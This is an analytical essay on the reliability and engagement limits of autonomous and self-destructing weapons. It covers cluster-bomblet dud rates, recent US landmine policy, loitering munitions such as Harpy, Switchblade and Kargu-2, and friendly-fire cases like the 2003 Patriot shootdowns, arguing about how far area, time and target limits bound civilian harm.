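Ground, weather and people all differ between a test range and a war. Bomblets weigh so little that mud or plants can cushion their fall, and their ribbons catch in branches. In 1999 Norwegian testers planted spruce trees on the range, found no bomblets caught in them, and concluded that vegetation made no difference. In Lebanon, however, many bomblets caught in olive trees. Crews under stress also set fuzes wrongly. More powerful propellant charges spin the shell faster, which damages more bomblets. The strongest charge in the Norwegian trial produced a failure rate of 1.47 per cent, and some armies' guns can fire stronger charges.

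These causes do not fully explain the tenfold difference. The ground in Lebanon was mostly hard and stony, the bomblets had been stored well, and the Israeli crews were professionals and not under fire. King and colleagues consider these conditions favourable, and expect worse results from old stocks fired into soft ground. They don't say how much each cause contributed, and probably nobody can determine that.

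Tests can also overstate dud rates. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1993) cautioned that dud rates in combat might differ from those in acceptance tests, and gave the example of rockets that had a 23 per cent dud rate after testers chilled them to −25°F (−32°C). The Army had not retested them at the temperatures of the Gulf War.

### How governments and makers defended the figures

Governments that stocked the M85 did not simply accept the Lebanese results. Switzerland, which makes its own version, claimed that technical changes made it different from the Israeli one. King and colleagues reply that small design changes would not affect most causes of failure. Britain's defence ministry had already tested its version in Norway in 2005 and found a failure rate of 2.3 per cent. It combined this with a rate of 0.74 per cent from acceptance tests and announced an overall rate of 1.9 per cent.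 The average may be arithmetically correct, but it mixes two kinds of test and does not give the failure rate for either.

A more common defence is to count only "hazardous" duds, meaning those that had armed. Some sources put the M85's hazardous dud rate at 0.06 per cent. The concrete-mixer test is the best evidence against this defence, because nearly a fifth of the unarmed M85 duds exploded after rough handling.

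The dispute has returned in recent years. Norwegian People's Aid has reissued the 2007 study, and in its *Notice of Re-release* it rejects claims that a bomblet can achieve a 1 per cent failure rate in combat. The notice cites Lithuania's September 2024 decision to withdraw from the Convention on Cluster Munitions. It adds that even a 1 per cent rate would have left about 40,000 duds in southern Lebanon, where Israel fired some four million bomblets of all types.

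There is still a case for self-destruct mechanisms, though it is weaker than their supporters claimed. In Lebanon, the M85 failed much less often than the older American bomblets, which had no such mechanism, but part of that difference may come from better design, manufacture and storage. It seems more prudent to plan for a dud rate of several per cent than for one in 10,000, at least until a weapon has its own field record.

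### US landmine policy since 2020

The United States has changed its rules on anti-personnel mines three times since 2020. President Obama had limited their use to the Korean peninsula, and President Trump cancelled that limit in January 2020. President Biden restored it in 2022. On 2 December 2025 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, announced in a memo that Trump had rescinded the Biden policy, and ordered a review to recommend a new one within 90 days (Department of War, 2025). The memo also contains an interim policy.

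The interim policy sets no geographic limits on mines. Regional commanders may authorise them in major contingencies or "other exceptional circumstances", and then inform the secretary as soon as practicable. But US forces may use only mines that both self-destruct and self-deactivate. All activated mines, including anti-vehicle mines and those that soldiers lay by hand, must be designed to self-destruct within 30 days, which goes further than Amended Protocol II. The policy sets no maximum failure rate of its own. The protocol's limits of 10 per cent and one in 1,000 still apply to scattered anti-personnel mines, but anti-vehicle mines are subject only to the design requirement.

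The 90 days ran out on 2 March 2026. The interim policy remains in force until Hegseth signs a replacement, and it is unclear whether he has. *Understanding Landmines*, by the Quaker lobby group FCNL, describes current US policy as having no ban on anti-personnel mines.

The policy depends on mines reliably disarming themselves. The memo asserts that mines with these features "do not pose a long-term hazard". The Washington Times (2020) reported that when Trump first lifted the limit, defence officials put the chance of an anti-personnel mine still being active after its set period at six in a million. Even if that figure is right, it counts only mines that still work, as the proving-ground tests did, and not all those that remain intact.

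Officials also responded to the evidence from Kuwait by saying, according to DefenceTalk, that the newer mines were a "significant departure" from those of the Gulf War. That is hard to reconcile with the Defense Department's 2002 statement to GAO that all US mines since 1970 had used the same design for self-destruction and self-deactivation. Engineers may have changed the design after 2002. But the interim policy also tells the services to keep every mine that is operable and safe, so many old ones presumably remain in stock. The policy requires the services to keep checking the reliability of both mechanisms as the mines age.

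The US Army is testing one of its older systems, the Volcano mine dispenser, in a new role. In May 2026 soldiers in Michigan fired a Volcano by remote control from a driverless truck, and the system then laid two minefields without human help (Sampson, 2026, *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying*). A full load is up to 960 mines, which cover about 13 hectares. If 2 to 5 per cent fail to self-destruct, as the Army's 1998 manual warned, a full load will leave about 19 to 48 mines behind.

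## The limits that loitering munitions in service carry

Makers of loitering munitions publish range, endurance and warhead weight, but much less about how large a search area an operator can set or what the munition does if it finds no target. An RAF briefing lists such settings for Brimstone, but no similar list seems to be public for the weapons below. Public information about their limits comes from brochures, combat footage, wreckage and a few studies, which often conflict.

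### Harpy

Israel's Harpy is the real weapon closest to the radar hunter in the running example. Its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), advertises it as "Fully Autonomous" and says that crews can launch it without knowing where the target is. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) compiles published details of Harpy and 23 other munitions. An operator sets Harpy's loitering area with a programmed route or GPS coordinates, and Harpy searches there for radar signals in frequency bands chosen beforehand. It can stay in the air for nine hours and communicate over 200 km.

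A circle with a 200 km radius covers about 125,700 square kilometres, nearly 8,000 times the area of the 4 by 4 km box. A commander could set a much smaller area, but the largest area that Harpy accepts does not seem to be public.

It would be reckless to let a munition hunt lorries for nine hours. The chance of a civilian lookalike arriving in that time would stay within 5 per cent only if lookalikes appeared no more than about once a week. Radars are a safer class of target because most civilian radars, except those on ships and aircraft, stay in one place, and planners can list them before launch. Harpy's restriction to radars therefore has to provide much of the protection that a small area and a short window would give in another weapon.

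That limit does not protect people standing beside the radar, and Harpy has no camera through which an operator could see them. If the radar stops transmitting, the munition breaks off its attack and resumes the search, according to Bode and Watts. This saves the munition for another target and keeps it from diving at a place where it can no longer detect a radar.

According to the hobby website Weapons Parade, Harpy destroys itself if it runs out of fuel without finding a target. This is plausible, but IAI's product page does not mention it, and there seems to be no public figure for how often the mechanism fails. The Gulf War mines are a reason for some doubt about unsupported claims of self-destruction.

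It is also unclear whether any armed force has used Harpy autonomously in combat. IAI developed a data link for it around 2000 to let an operator designate targets remotely.

### Harop and Mini Harpy

Harop, which IAI unveiled in 2009, leaves the choice of target to a person. In the company's description, which Bode and Watts quote, the munition flies by itself to a preset "Holding Area" and circles there. An operator then directs it to a target area, picks a target on the video from its camera and orders the attack. The operator can call off the attack and try again with the same munition.

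The crew enters a holding area, which limits where Harop waits but not where it may attack. IAI's description does not suggest that software would block an attack elsewhere, so the engagement area seems to exist only in the crew's orders. FlightGlobal's *IAI's Harop ups the stakes on SEAD* gives Harop's endurance as six hours, with a satellite link for choosing targets throughout, while Bode and Watts give nine. The difference matters less than it would for Harpy because an operator is watching.

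Azerbaijan had about 50 Harops when it fought Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020. It reportedly converted old An-2 biplanes to remote control and flew them towards Armenian air defences. When the Armenian radars tracked the biplanes, Harops attacked the radars. Footage of a radar exploding cannot show how the Harop found it. An analyst quoted by Bode and Watts wrote that Harop picked up the radar signal itself, which would make it similar to Harpy. But IAI's brochure *Mini Harpy* (2025) describes a newer munition as the only one with both a camera and a radar-homing receiver. If the brochure is right, Harop has no such receiver, and an operator probably found the radars on video or from other intelligence.

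The Mini Harpy brochure advertises "automatic search and engagement" of targets "of all types", and also a "Man in the Loop" to avoid collateral damage. IAI's web page lists both fully autonomous and supervised operation. These statements are compatible if the crew can choose the mode, but in that case an order can remove the requirement for a human decision. "All types" may be a marketing exaggeration, since the munition presumably needs a stored description of its targets, but the published wording sets no limit on the target class.

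In Janes' *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition*, an IAI executive said the company designed the Mini Harpy for targets that "blink" for a few seconds at a time, and that the weapon would destroy them within seconds. An operator who has to approve an attack in that time can check very little.

### Switchblade and the wave-off

The American company AeroVironment makes two Switchblades, the small 300 for use against people and light vehicles and the larger 600 for use against armour. The 300 stays in the air for well under half an hour. The operator watches its video and marks a target, which the munition then follows without further steering, even if the target moves. The operator can call off the dive, or "wave off" the munition, until shortly before impact.

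The battery is the main fixed limit. AeroVironment does not advertise a built-in engagement area or list of permitted targets, so the crew and their orders determine both. The advantage is that a person can notice a farmer beside the target, which Harpy cannot do. But the operator can wave off the attack only if the link holds and they see the farmer early enough, which in the earlier example meant within three seconds of the start of the dive.

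The operator's role also seems to depend more on policy than on engineering. AeroVironment officials have said that the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today". The Australian maker DefendTex has said that its munitions will never attack without human confirmation, but nobody could verify this promise by inspecting today's munitions, because it concerns future software.

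One person may also have to supervise several munitions. Poland's WB Group claims that one operator can control up to ten of its Warmates in a coordinated attack. If all ten each detected a target within the same minute, the operator would have an average of six seconds to judge each target.

### What the Libya report says about the Kargu-2

The Kargu-2, a 7 kg quadcopter from the Turkish company STM, has a range of 10 km and flies for up to 30 minutes. It became famous because of a few sentences in a 548-page report on breaches of the arms embargo on Libya. Those sentences are about an offensive that began in March 2020, when the UN-backed government in Tripoli, with Turkish help, drove back the forces of Khalifa Haftar.

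The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's convoys and retreating troops. It added that the autonomous weapons had been programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator, which it called a true "fire, forget and find" capability. Many news outlets concluded that autonomous weapons might have hunted people for the first time.

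The passage supports less than that, because the word "or" leaves open which weapons attacked the convoys, and a munition that can attack without a link may still have had one. The Lieber Institute's legal analysis *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone. In the panel's report, "significant casualties" refers to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems, though some readers took it to mean his troops.

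Outsiders also cannot check how the panel knew what the munitions were programmed to do. The panel drew on confidential military sources, UN reporting, think-tank papers, social media and its own analysis for this part of its report.

Specialists disagree about the passage. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case by Rešlová, reprints an article for which The Verge interviewed two of them. Zachary Kallenborn thought that the report "heavily implies" the use of machine learning in the attack. Jack McDonald agreed that the Kargu-2 could operate autonomously but did not accept that it was known to have done so. He also noted that howitzers and long-range missiles were used in the same fighting, which makes it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

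STM denied the story, and Bode and Watts quote its chief executive as saying that the Kargu-2 cannot select and attack a target "unless an operator pushes the button". In 2018, however, the company had advertised "both autonomous and manual modes", and its video seemed to show the drone identifying a parked pick-up truck before hitting it. After the UN report appeared, STM's brochures described only the navigation as autonomous. Bode and Watts think STM probably changed only how it described the weapon.

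There is therefore fairly good evidence that the Kargu-2 could attack without approval, though most of it is its maker's old advertising. The evidence that it did so in Libya is weak. Better photographs would not help much because, as Kallenborn put it, a Kargu-2 "used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". Wreckage can show which sensors and battery a munition carried, but investigators would need its stored data or the crew's testimony to find out whether a person chose the target.

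### Finishing an attack after the link is lost

In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the radio link between an operator and a small attack drone. Hills and buildings can also block the signal as the drone descends towards its target. Both armies now use drones that finish the attack by machine vision when the link is lost.

In the simplest version, the operator marks a vehicle on the video while the link still works. The software stores that patch of the picture, looks for the most similar patch in each new frame, and steers to keep it in the centre. The software does not classify the target, so it has no class limit and would track a bus in the same way as a tank. But a person has chosen the target, and the period without supervision is short. If the link fails 600 metres from the target and the drone flies at 30 metres per second, it is unsupervised for 20 seconds.

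Such a drone is semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09. The ICRC also does not consider a weapon autonomous merely because it locks on to a target that a person has already chosen. But the operator can no longer call off the attack, and people who come near the vehicle during those 20 seconds have no protection.

The drone's classification depends more on what it does if it loses sight of the vehicle. If the vehicle drives behind trees, the software could abandon the attack, look for the same vehicle where it should reappear, or accept any vehicle it recognises as military. With the last option, the drone selects a target itself, and its classifier's errors matter as they would in a wider search. A buyer may not be able to tell from a phrase such as "automatic terminal guidance" which option the designer chose.

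Ukrainian intelligence says Russia's V2U finds its own targets. It has access to wrecks, but it also belongs to one side in the war. There seems to be no reliable public information on the V2U's search area, its time window or how it disarms itself.

Ukrainian claims also need careful reading. In October 2022 Lieutenant Colonel Yaroslav Honchar said that Ukraine was already conducting "fully robotic operations, without human intervention". He could have meant that drones chose their own targets, or that they flew a programmed route to a target a person had chosen.

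### The limits side by side

| System | Fixed in the weapon | Entered before launch | Left to the crew | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Senses only radio signals; nine hours of flight; reported self-destruction | Loitering area, frequency bands | Whether to launch; choosing the target if it has a data link | Good on the target class, weak on self-destruction |
| Harop | Six or nine hours of flight | Holding area | Target, place of attack, wave-off | Mostly the maker's; footage shows hits but not who chose the target |
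| Mini Harpy | One hour of flight; 100 km range | Not published | Apparently, whether a person approves each attack | Maker's claims only |
| Switchblade 300 | Well under half an hour of flight | Not published | Target, place of attack, wave-off | Mostly the maker's |
| Kargu-2 | 30 minutes of flight; 10 km range | Target coordinates, in one advertised mode | Target, according to STM since 2021 | Contradictory; use without approval in Libya unproven |
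| Drones with simple machine-vision tracking | Battery | Often nothing, as the operator marks the target in flight | Target, and wave-off until the link fails | Method well understood; designs vary |
| V2U | Battery | Presumably a route or area, and target types | Whether to launch | Mainly Ukrainian intelligence |

The fixed limits in the table are mostly endurance and range. Only Harpy also has a published sensor limit that rules out most civilian objects as targets. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* contrasts loitering munitions, whose flight time is limited, with mines that can stay in place for long periods.

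### A survey of 24 munitions

Bode and Watts, two researchers in international politics, finished their catalogue of 24 loitering munitions in April 2023. The munitions came from companies in ten countries, and at least 16 states had acquired one or more of them. In choosing them, the researchers favoured leading exporters, newer producers and weapons that armies had used in combat. They took their information from makers and defence ministries where they could, and otherwise from the press, other catalogues and social media. They also studied the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine.

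All 24 munitions could apparently navigate by themselves to some degree. At least eight seemed to have software for recognising targets or other objects, but the researchers found references to AI for only two, the Kargu-2 and Russia's Lancet-3. Fourteen had warheads or target profiles for attacks on people, and makers advertised 18 for use in populated areas. Most makers said a person approves each attack, and most of the munitions reportedly let the operator call off an attack already under way.

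Bode and Watts conclude that many munitions have a "latent" ability to attack without approval, which an army could choose to use. They also argue that operators under fire may approve the software's suggestions without much scrutiny, making human control only nominal. The second argument applies even if the makers describe the operator's role truthfully.

The evidence for the latent ability is weaker. A munition that can follow a marked target may not be able to find one itself, and only a third of the munitions in the catalogue seemed to have recognition software. Michael Horowitz, who later led the update of Directive 3000.09, said in 2022 that makers promote autonomy that often only corrects a munition's flight towards a target a person has identified. Bode and Watts quote this objection and accept that they cannot verify how armies use the weapons. They add that makers have an interest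 in exaggerating autonomy to buyers and playing it down before the United Nations.

The counts describe the catalogue, not the world's stockpiles. The catalogue includes weapons that never entered service, such as Britain's cancelled Fire Shadow, and leaves out Iran's Shahed-136, which Russia has fired in large numbers. Analysts say the Shahed flies to fixed coordinates and does not search for a target.

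The study gives ranges of 5 to 50 km for the munitions meant for people and armour, and treats everything within that radius as a place where a strike might occur. For 50 km, that is about 7,850 square kilometres. An enforced engagement area would make this much smaller, as would an operator who picks one vehicle on a screen. But if the engagement area exists only in orders, 7,850 square kilometres is a fair measure of where the weapon itself could strike.

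### The ICRC's snapshot

The ICRC's October 2025 paper found that almost all autonomous weapons have a human supervisor. This finding is more reassuring about current practice, partly because the paper covers different weapons, including systems that defend ships and vehicles but only "certain" loitering munitions. A Harop or Switchblade whose operator chooses every target falls outside the ICRC's definition, so the paper contains little about the most common way of using such weapons.

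The snapshot gives no counts either. It is an informed summary by an organisation that talks to armed forces, not a survey that another researcher could repeat. It warns that hacking, deception and unforeseen interactions between weapons make autonomous weapons less reliable in war than in peacetime.

Besides the interest in more kinds of target and place, the paper lists AI in targeting, swarms and greater autonomy as trends that could erode current limits. It cites the study by Bode and Watts as one of its sources for these trends, so the two are not independent findings.

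The ICRC had told governments much the same thing in an August 2021 statement, which Rešlová also reprints. It said that armed forces mostly used autonomous weapons against military objects, for limited periods, in restricted areas without civilians and under close supervision. The ICRC already saw interest in using them over wider areas, for longer searches and in cities. Four years later its description of normal practice had hardly changed, which suggests that armies were moving more slowly than their interest implied. It could also mean that a summary of usual practice did not yet include the newest practices in Ukraine.

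### Wider areas, longer searches, broader classes

The evidence is clearest for broader classes of target. Harpy attacks radars, but since the early 2010s makers have developed many small munitions for infantry to use against people and light vehicles. Azerbaijan's targets seem to have broadened during a six-week war, from radars and missile launchers to artillery, armour, supply lines and soldiers in assembly areas. A person probably chose the target in most of these attacks, so they show that the weapons were used against more kinds of target, but not necessarily that the weapons selected more kinds automatically.

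Search times have not clearly increased. Harpy, a design of the 1980s and 1990s, can search for nine hours. The munitions for use against people and armour in Bode and Watts's catalogue fly for between 15 minutes and six hours. The advertised endurance of the Mini Harpy fell from two hours when Janes reported its launch in 2019 to one hour in the 2025 brochure. IAI has not said why, and the change may reflect a heavier design or a more accurate figure.

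Most newer loitering munitions have a shorter range than Harpy, but makers have begun to launch them from aircraft and larger drones. The American company Kratos launched a Switchblade from a drone and said that this extended its reach "by orders of magnitude". A munition launched this way can search far from its crew, though still only for as long as its battery lasts.

Whether limits have loosened or tightened also depends on which older system is used for comparison. *Increasing complexity* (2023), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, contrasts newer weapons with older systems that shoot down incoming projectiles. The user of those systems is close by, knows roughly where force will be used, and can switch the weapon off if the surroundings change. Loitering munitions have much looser limits than those systems. But Harpy is also an older system, and it searches far from its users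 without needing their approval. Compared with Harpy, a Switchblade can attack a much broader class of targets, but its flight is far shorter and a person chooses each target.

Most newer munitions therefore rely on the operator for the protection that Harpy gets from its narrow target class. This may be a good trade while the link works, because the operator can recognise a bus or a surrendering soldier. If jamming later leads an army to let the same munition choose its own targets, the munition has neither the operator's judgement nor a narrow target class. The army would then have to add a limit on targets that the original design did not need.

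## How far the limits bound harm

If jamming leaves a munition to choose its own target, the engagement limits provide most of the remaining protection for people nearby. They work far better against some harms than others, depending on what would have to change to prevent each one.

### Three kinds of harm

Some harm comes from attacks outside the limits. The radar hunter might drift 30 km and dive at a town, or its clock might restart so that it attacks after the window has closed. Enforced limits prevent these attacks unless a check fails or receives a false position or time.

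A munition can also hit the wrong object while staying within its limits. For example, it may be inside its box and within its half hour when its software misclassifies a civilian weather radar as the military one in its library. A smaller box and a shorter search make this rarer because the munition encounters fewer look-alikes, but it can still happen if even one remains.

Harm can also come from the limits users set. A planner may type the wrong coordinates, a library entry may cover too much, or the commander may pick an hour when the road is full of people going to market. A more reliable check then only makes the munition more certain to follow those limits. The limits also matter in the case of the farmer who walks past the right radar, because only a different box, a different hour or a decision not to launch would have saved him. His death doesn't necessarily mean that the commander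 broke the law, or even chose badly.

### A hundred munitions

The figures in this example are invented to illustrate the proportions. A commander launches 100 munitions, each with one warhead, to search for half an hour. Each munition meets on average one civilian object that resembles its target, and the sensors and software wrongly identify 2 per cent of these objects as targets. On one mission in 1,000, the area or time limit fails and the munition attacks something outside that limit.

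*wrong attacks inside the limits = 100 × 1 × 0.02 = 2.0*

*wrong attacks outside the limits = 100 × 0.001 = 0.1*

The commander should therefore expect about 2.1 wrong attacks. If engineers make the limits a thousand times more reliable, so that they fail on one mission in a million, the expected number of wrong attacks outside the limits falls to 0.0001, but the total falls only to about 2.0.

| Change | Inside the limits | Outside the limits | Total |
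|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| Limits a thousand times more reliable | 2.0 | 0.0001 | 2.0 |
| False acceptance cut to 1% | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Search cut to ten minutes | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Search extended to an hour | 4.0 | 0.1 | 4.1 |

The last two rows assume that look-alikes turn up at a steady rate. In this example, shortening the search by 20 minutes would reduce harm far more than perfecting the check that ends it.

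The half-hour window prevents most of the attacks on look-alikes that would occur without a time limit. If the munitions searched for five hours, each would meet ten look-alikes on average, and about 18 of the 100 would attack one. The table shows that when look-alikes are common, there is little to gain from making a limit more reliable if it already holds 999 times in 1,000.

But in a nearly empty place where only one munition in 100 met a look-alike, the expected number of wrong attacks inside the limits would be 0.02, a fifth of the number outside. A better area check would be the most useful improvement in such a place. An attack outside the limits may also do more damage than one inside, because the staff has not looked at the ground outside them.

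The calculation assumes that the software examines each look-alike once and that its errors are independent. It also assumes that no munition finds a real target first, since doing so would use up the warhead and lower the figures. It treats every failure of a limit as leading to a wrong attack, which is pessimistic because a stray munition may find nothing it accepts as a target. It assumes the planner entered the right limits, so it excludes any harm from wrong ones. It counts attacks rather than deaths, and it excludes harm to bystanders near correct targets and harm from munitions that find no target and then fail to disarm.

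The 2 per cent figure is probably the least certain. If fog or unfamiliar ground raised it to 10 per cent, the expected number inside the limits would increase to between nine and ten, and no improvement to the area or time check could offset that increase.

### The ceiling set by the warheads

A hundred munitions with one warhead each can carry out at most 100 attacks, however badly their software fails. This is the most reliable bound because it doesn't depend on a sensor, a map or a clock.

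In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a paper for the think tank CNAS, Scharre (2016) uses "damage potential" to mean the damage that a failing system could do before a person can correct it. He compares four ways to attack radars, all of which could use the same seeker and recognition software. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that somebody has already located. Harpy searches for hours, so it is more likely to come across a wrong target, but it can hit only one target. A reusable drone that asks for approval before each shot can also make only one mistake before its operator has a chance to stop it. A reusable drone that needs no approval could go on attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

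An expendable munition is less dangerous by this measure than a reusable autonomous aircraft, even if both recognise targets equally well. Scharre adds that nobody would send a Harpy on patrol in peacetime, because it can't return. A reusable drone could patrol during a crisis, and whether a war starts might in effect depend on its software.

The ceiling limits the number of attacks but not their consequences. One warhead can hit a full bus or a tank of toxic chemicals. Of the wider effects, Scharre is most concerned about unintended escalation, for example if a weapon attacks a legitimate enemy target when its own side did not want to fight. If a munition sank a neutral country's patrol boat, it would use only one warhead, but the response could kill many more people than were aboard. An accident can also make an army stop trusting the weapon, which leaves the troops it was protecting exposed.

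Computer malware shows how much difference built-in limits can make. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), Scharre recalls that Stuxnet, built to damage Iranian centrifuges, spread to computers in 150 countries. It caused no collateral damage there because its designers had included several safeguards. Russia's NotPetya had none and did about $10 billion in damage. Stuxnet is good evidence that built-in conditions can limit the harm from a weapon that has spread far beyond its intended area. But its designers could describe their target precisely in software, which is much harder to do for a tank in a wood.

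### The same error in every munition

Munitions of one type can all make the same mistake, because they run the same software and often carry limits from the same planning file. This section has so far assumed that their errors are independent. Scharre gives the example of eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific, whose onboard computers all shut down as they crossed the international date line. Nobody had tested that crossing, and the aircraft all had the same fault because they ran the same software.

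Suppose again that each of the 100 munitions has a 2 per cent chance of attacking a wrong object. The table compares independent errors with errors that are partly or wholly shared. In the last row, all of the risk comes from a single fault that affects either every munition or none. In the middle row, half of each munition's risk comes from such a fault.

| Type of error | Average wrong attacks | Chance of none | Chance of ten or more |
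|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2 | 13% | About 1 in 30,000 |
| Half shared | 2 | 36% | About 1 in 100 |
| Fully shared | 2 | 98% | 1 in 50 |

The average is the same in all three rows, but the chance of a disaster is about 600 times greater in the last row than in the first. Real cases would be less extreme, because a munition that mistakes tractors for tanks can attack a tractor only if it encounters one.

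The third column shows a less obvious problem, which is that a fully shared error is hard to detect. Nothing goes wrong in 49 operations out of 50, so an army could use the munitions dozens of times and come to trust them without seeing the fault. Independent errors would have shown up in most operations.

People make mistakes too, but Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of them would make the same mistake at the same moment. This advantage of human operators is smaller when they all depend on the same map or the same software to suggest targets.

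Mistakes in the limits themselves are especially likely to be shared across munitions. The 0.1 expected attacks outside the limits could come from single munitions occasionally straying, or from a planner loading the same wrong box into all 100 munitions on one occasion in 1,000. A more reliable check in each munition would help only in the first case.

A commander can reduce the danger of shared errors by launching in batches. If ten munitions go first and the staff checks what they hit before launching more, a fault that affects all of them causes at most ten wrong attacks instead of 100. If the munitions share every error, the average number of wrong attacks would fall from 2 to 0.2. Launching in batches only works if somebody can see the results quickly, and it gives up the surprise of a single large attack.

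### Patriot in 2003

The Patriot air-defence system, which missed a Scud at Dhahran in 1991 because of a clock error, shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. Unlike a loitering munition, a Patriot battery stays on the ground under a crew's supervision. But both weapons' software compares what the sensor detects with stored descriptions, and in Iraq many of the objects in the sky were ones Patriot was not supposed to attack.

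On the night of 22 March an RAF Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. The battery's crew queried the aircraft's transponder, which should automatically identify a friendly aircraft, but got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they did.

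The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the crew had followed their rules of engagement. The criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were "very broad" because they were based on many types in use around the world. The board thought they should have been "much tauter" and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. It also found that the crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

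This case fits two of the three kinds of harm. The Tornado was not an anti-radiation missile, so the software accepted a wrong object. But the aircraft's flight matched the stored description of one, so in another sense the software made no error, and the harm came from a badly chosen limit. A narrower description might have saved the crew, whereas a more accurate radar would have measured the same descent and led to the same classification.

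The transponder should have been a separate safeguard. The British board concluded that it had a fault the airmen didn't know about, most likely a loss of power. The missile battery also hadn't loaded the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The software counted the lack of a reply as one sign of an enemy, so a broken part on the aircraft made an attack more likely. This resembles the careless rule that permits an attack unless something forbids it. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation also blamed the transponder for the misidentification. The British board treated it as only one of several contributory factors, which seems fairer, since any large air force will sometimes fly with a broken transponder.

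After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who later led the Army's work on keeping Patriot crews alert, describes what followed in *Patriot Wars*. Units left the software in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby so that the software could not fire them. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer in charge ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare to fire. Because the software was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the interceptor destroyed it.

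The standby setting had served as an interlock until someone removed it without realising that this amounted to an order to fire. At that stage, a limit on the target class in the launcher's software could not have helped, because the interceptor was already searching with its own seeker. The remedy lay in the design of the crew's controls and the officer's knowledge of them.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The two mistaken shootdowns amount to about one per 20,000 sorties, but to 18 per cent of the 11 engagements that Hawley counts. The board estimated that, with some 60 batteries watching, there had been millions of opportunities for a mistake. A war of that size would average 0.1 mistaken shootdowns only if the rate were about one in 410,000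 sorties.

According to Hawley, after the two aircraft were shot down the Air Force barred Patriot units from engaging anything without its specific approval, even in self-defence. There is often too little time to get approval before a ballistic missile hits, so the decision in effect took Patriot out of the war. Scharre calls this loss of trust "even more catastrophic" than the shootdowns. That seems too strong, because no more missiles arrived for the Patriots to stop, though nobody could have known that at the time.

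On 1 March 2026, friendly fire over Kuwait brought down three American F-15s without killing anyone. New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported that most observers suspected a Kuwaiti Patriot battery, but the Wall Street Journal's anonymous sources blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet. Because the cause is disputed, the incident can't yet count as evidence about automated target recognition.

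### The Jag Vivek

On 12 December 1988 a US Navy jet fired a Harpoon anti-ship missile at a hulk on a range off Hawaii. The missile hit an Indian merchant ship, the *Jag Vivek*, and killed a 36-year-old crewman. According to Deseret News' *Navy Missile Accidentally Hits Indian Merchant Ship, Killing 1* (1988), the Navy said the pilot had fired so close to the ship's path that the missile's seeker homed in on the ship instead of the hulk.

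A person had chosen the hulk as the target, so this was not an autonomous attack. But the pilot fired while out of sight of both ships, and the seeker then had to find a ship by itself, as an autonomous munition would.

The Navy relied on keeping other ships away. It had closed the range to commercial shipping, given notice four days earlier and broadcast warnings by radio. The Navy said the *Jag Vivek* was in restricted waters, but the captain disagreed. He told reporters that he had followed a course the Navy gave him and that, 40 minutes before the missile struck, the range had told him he was out of the danger area, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (1988). The Navy promised to investigate, but no published result seems to be available.

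If the Navy was right, the missile hit the wrong object inside the permitted area. If the captain was right, the people who managed the area were at fault, and the harm came from a limit that was badly set or badly kept. Either way, there is no sign that the missile left its area or flew for too long, so even a perfect check on area and time would not have stopped it. The seeker also did its task, which was to find a ship.

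A short time window did not protect the ship either. At 684 miles an hour, a Harpoon covers its nominal range of 65 miles in under six minutes. A freighter making 15 knots moves less than 3 km in that time, so the *Jag Vivek* must have been near the missile's path already when the pilot fired. A careful search of the firing range just before launch should have revealed it. A Navy spokesman said that such surveillance was standard practice and that he found it hard to believe nobody had done it that day.

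The accident also shows a small flaw in using the number of warheads as the upper limit on harmful attacks. The practice missile carried no explosive, so the limit would have been zero. It would be safer to count munitions, because a 12-foot missile at that speed can kill without a warhead.

### The case that limits are enough

Robert Work, who was Deputy Secretary of Defense from 2014 to 2017, gives perhaps the fullest defence of autonomous weapons with limits in CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). He argues that once a person has decided on a lawful attack, the weapon may complete it alone within authorised bounds of place and time. The American weapons he describes attack only objects that match a library of approved targets, and search only an assigned area for an authorised period. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) notes that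 many anti-radar, anti-tank and anti-ship weapons already choose their final targets within limits that people set beforehand.

The best argument for this position is that the mistakes such weapons make are predictable. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) gives the example of an anti-tank weapon that may also attack heavy construction vehicles. A commander who knows this can check for building sites in the area. If there is one, the commander has to weigh the danger to civilians against the importance of the tanks, and consider whether another weapon would be more discriminate. On this view, the danger is a reason to reject some uses of the weapon rather than to reject it altogether.

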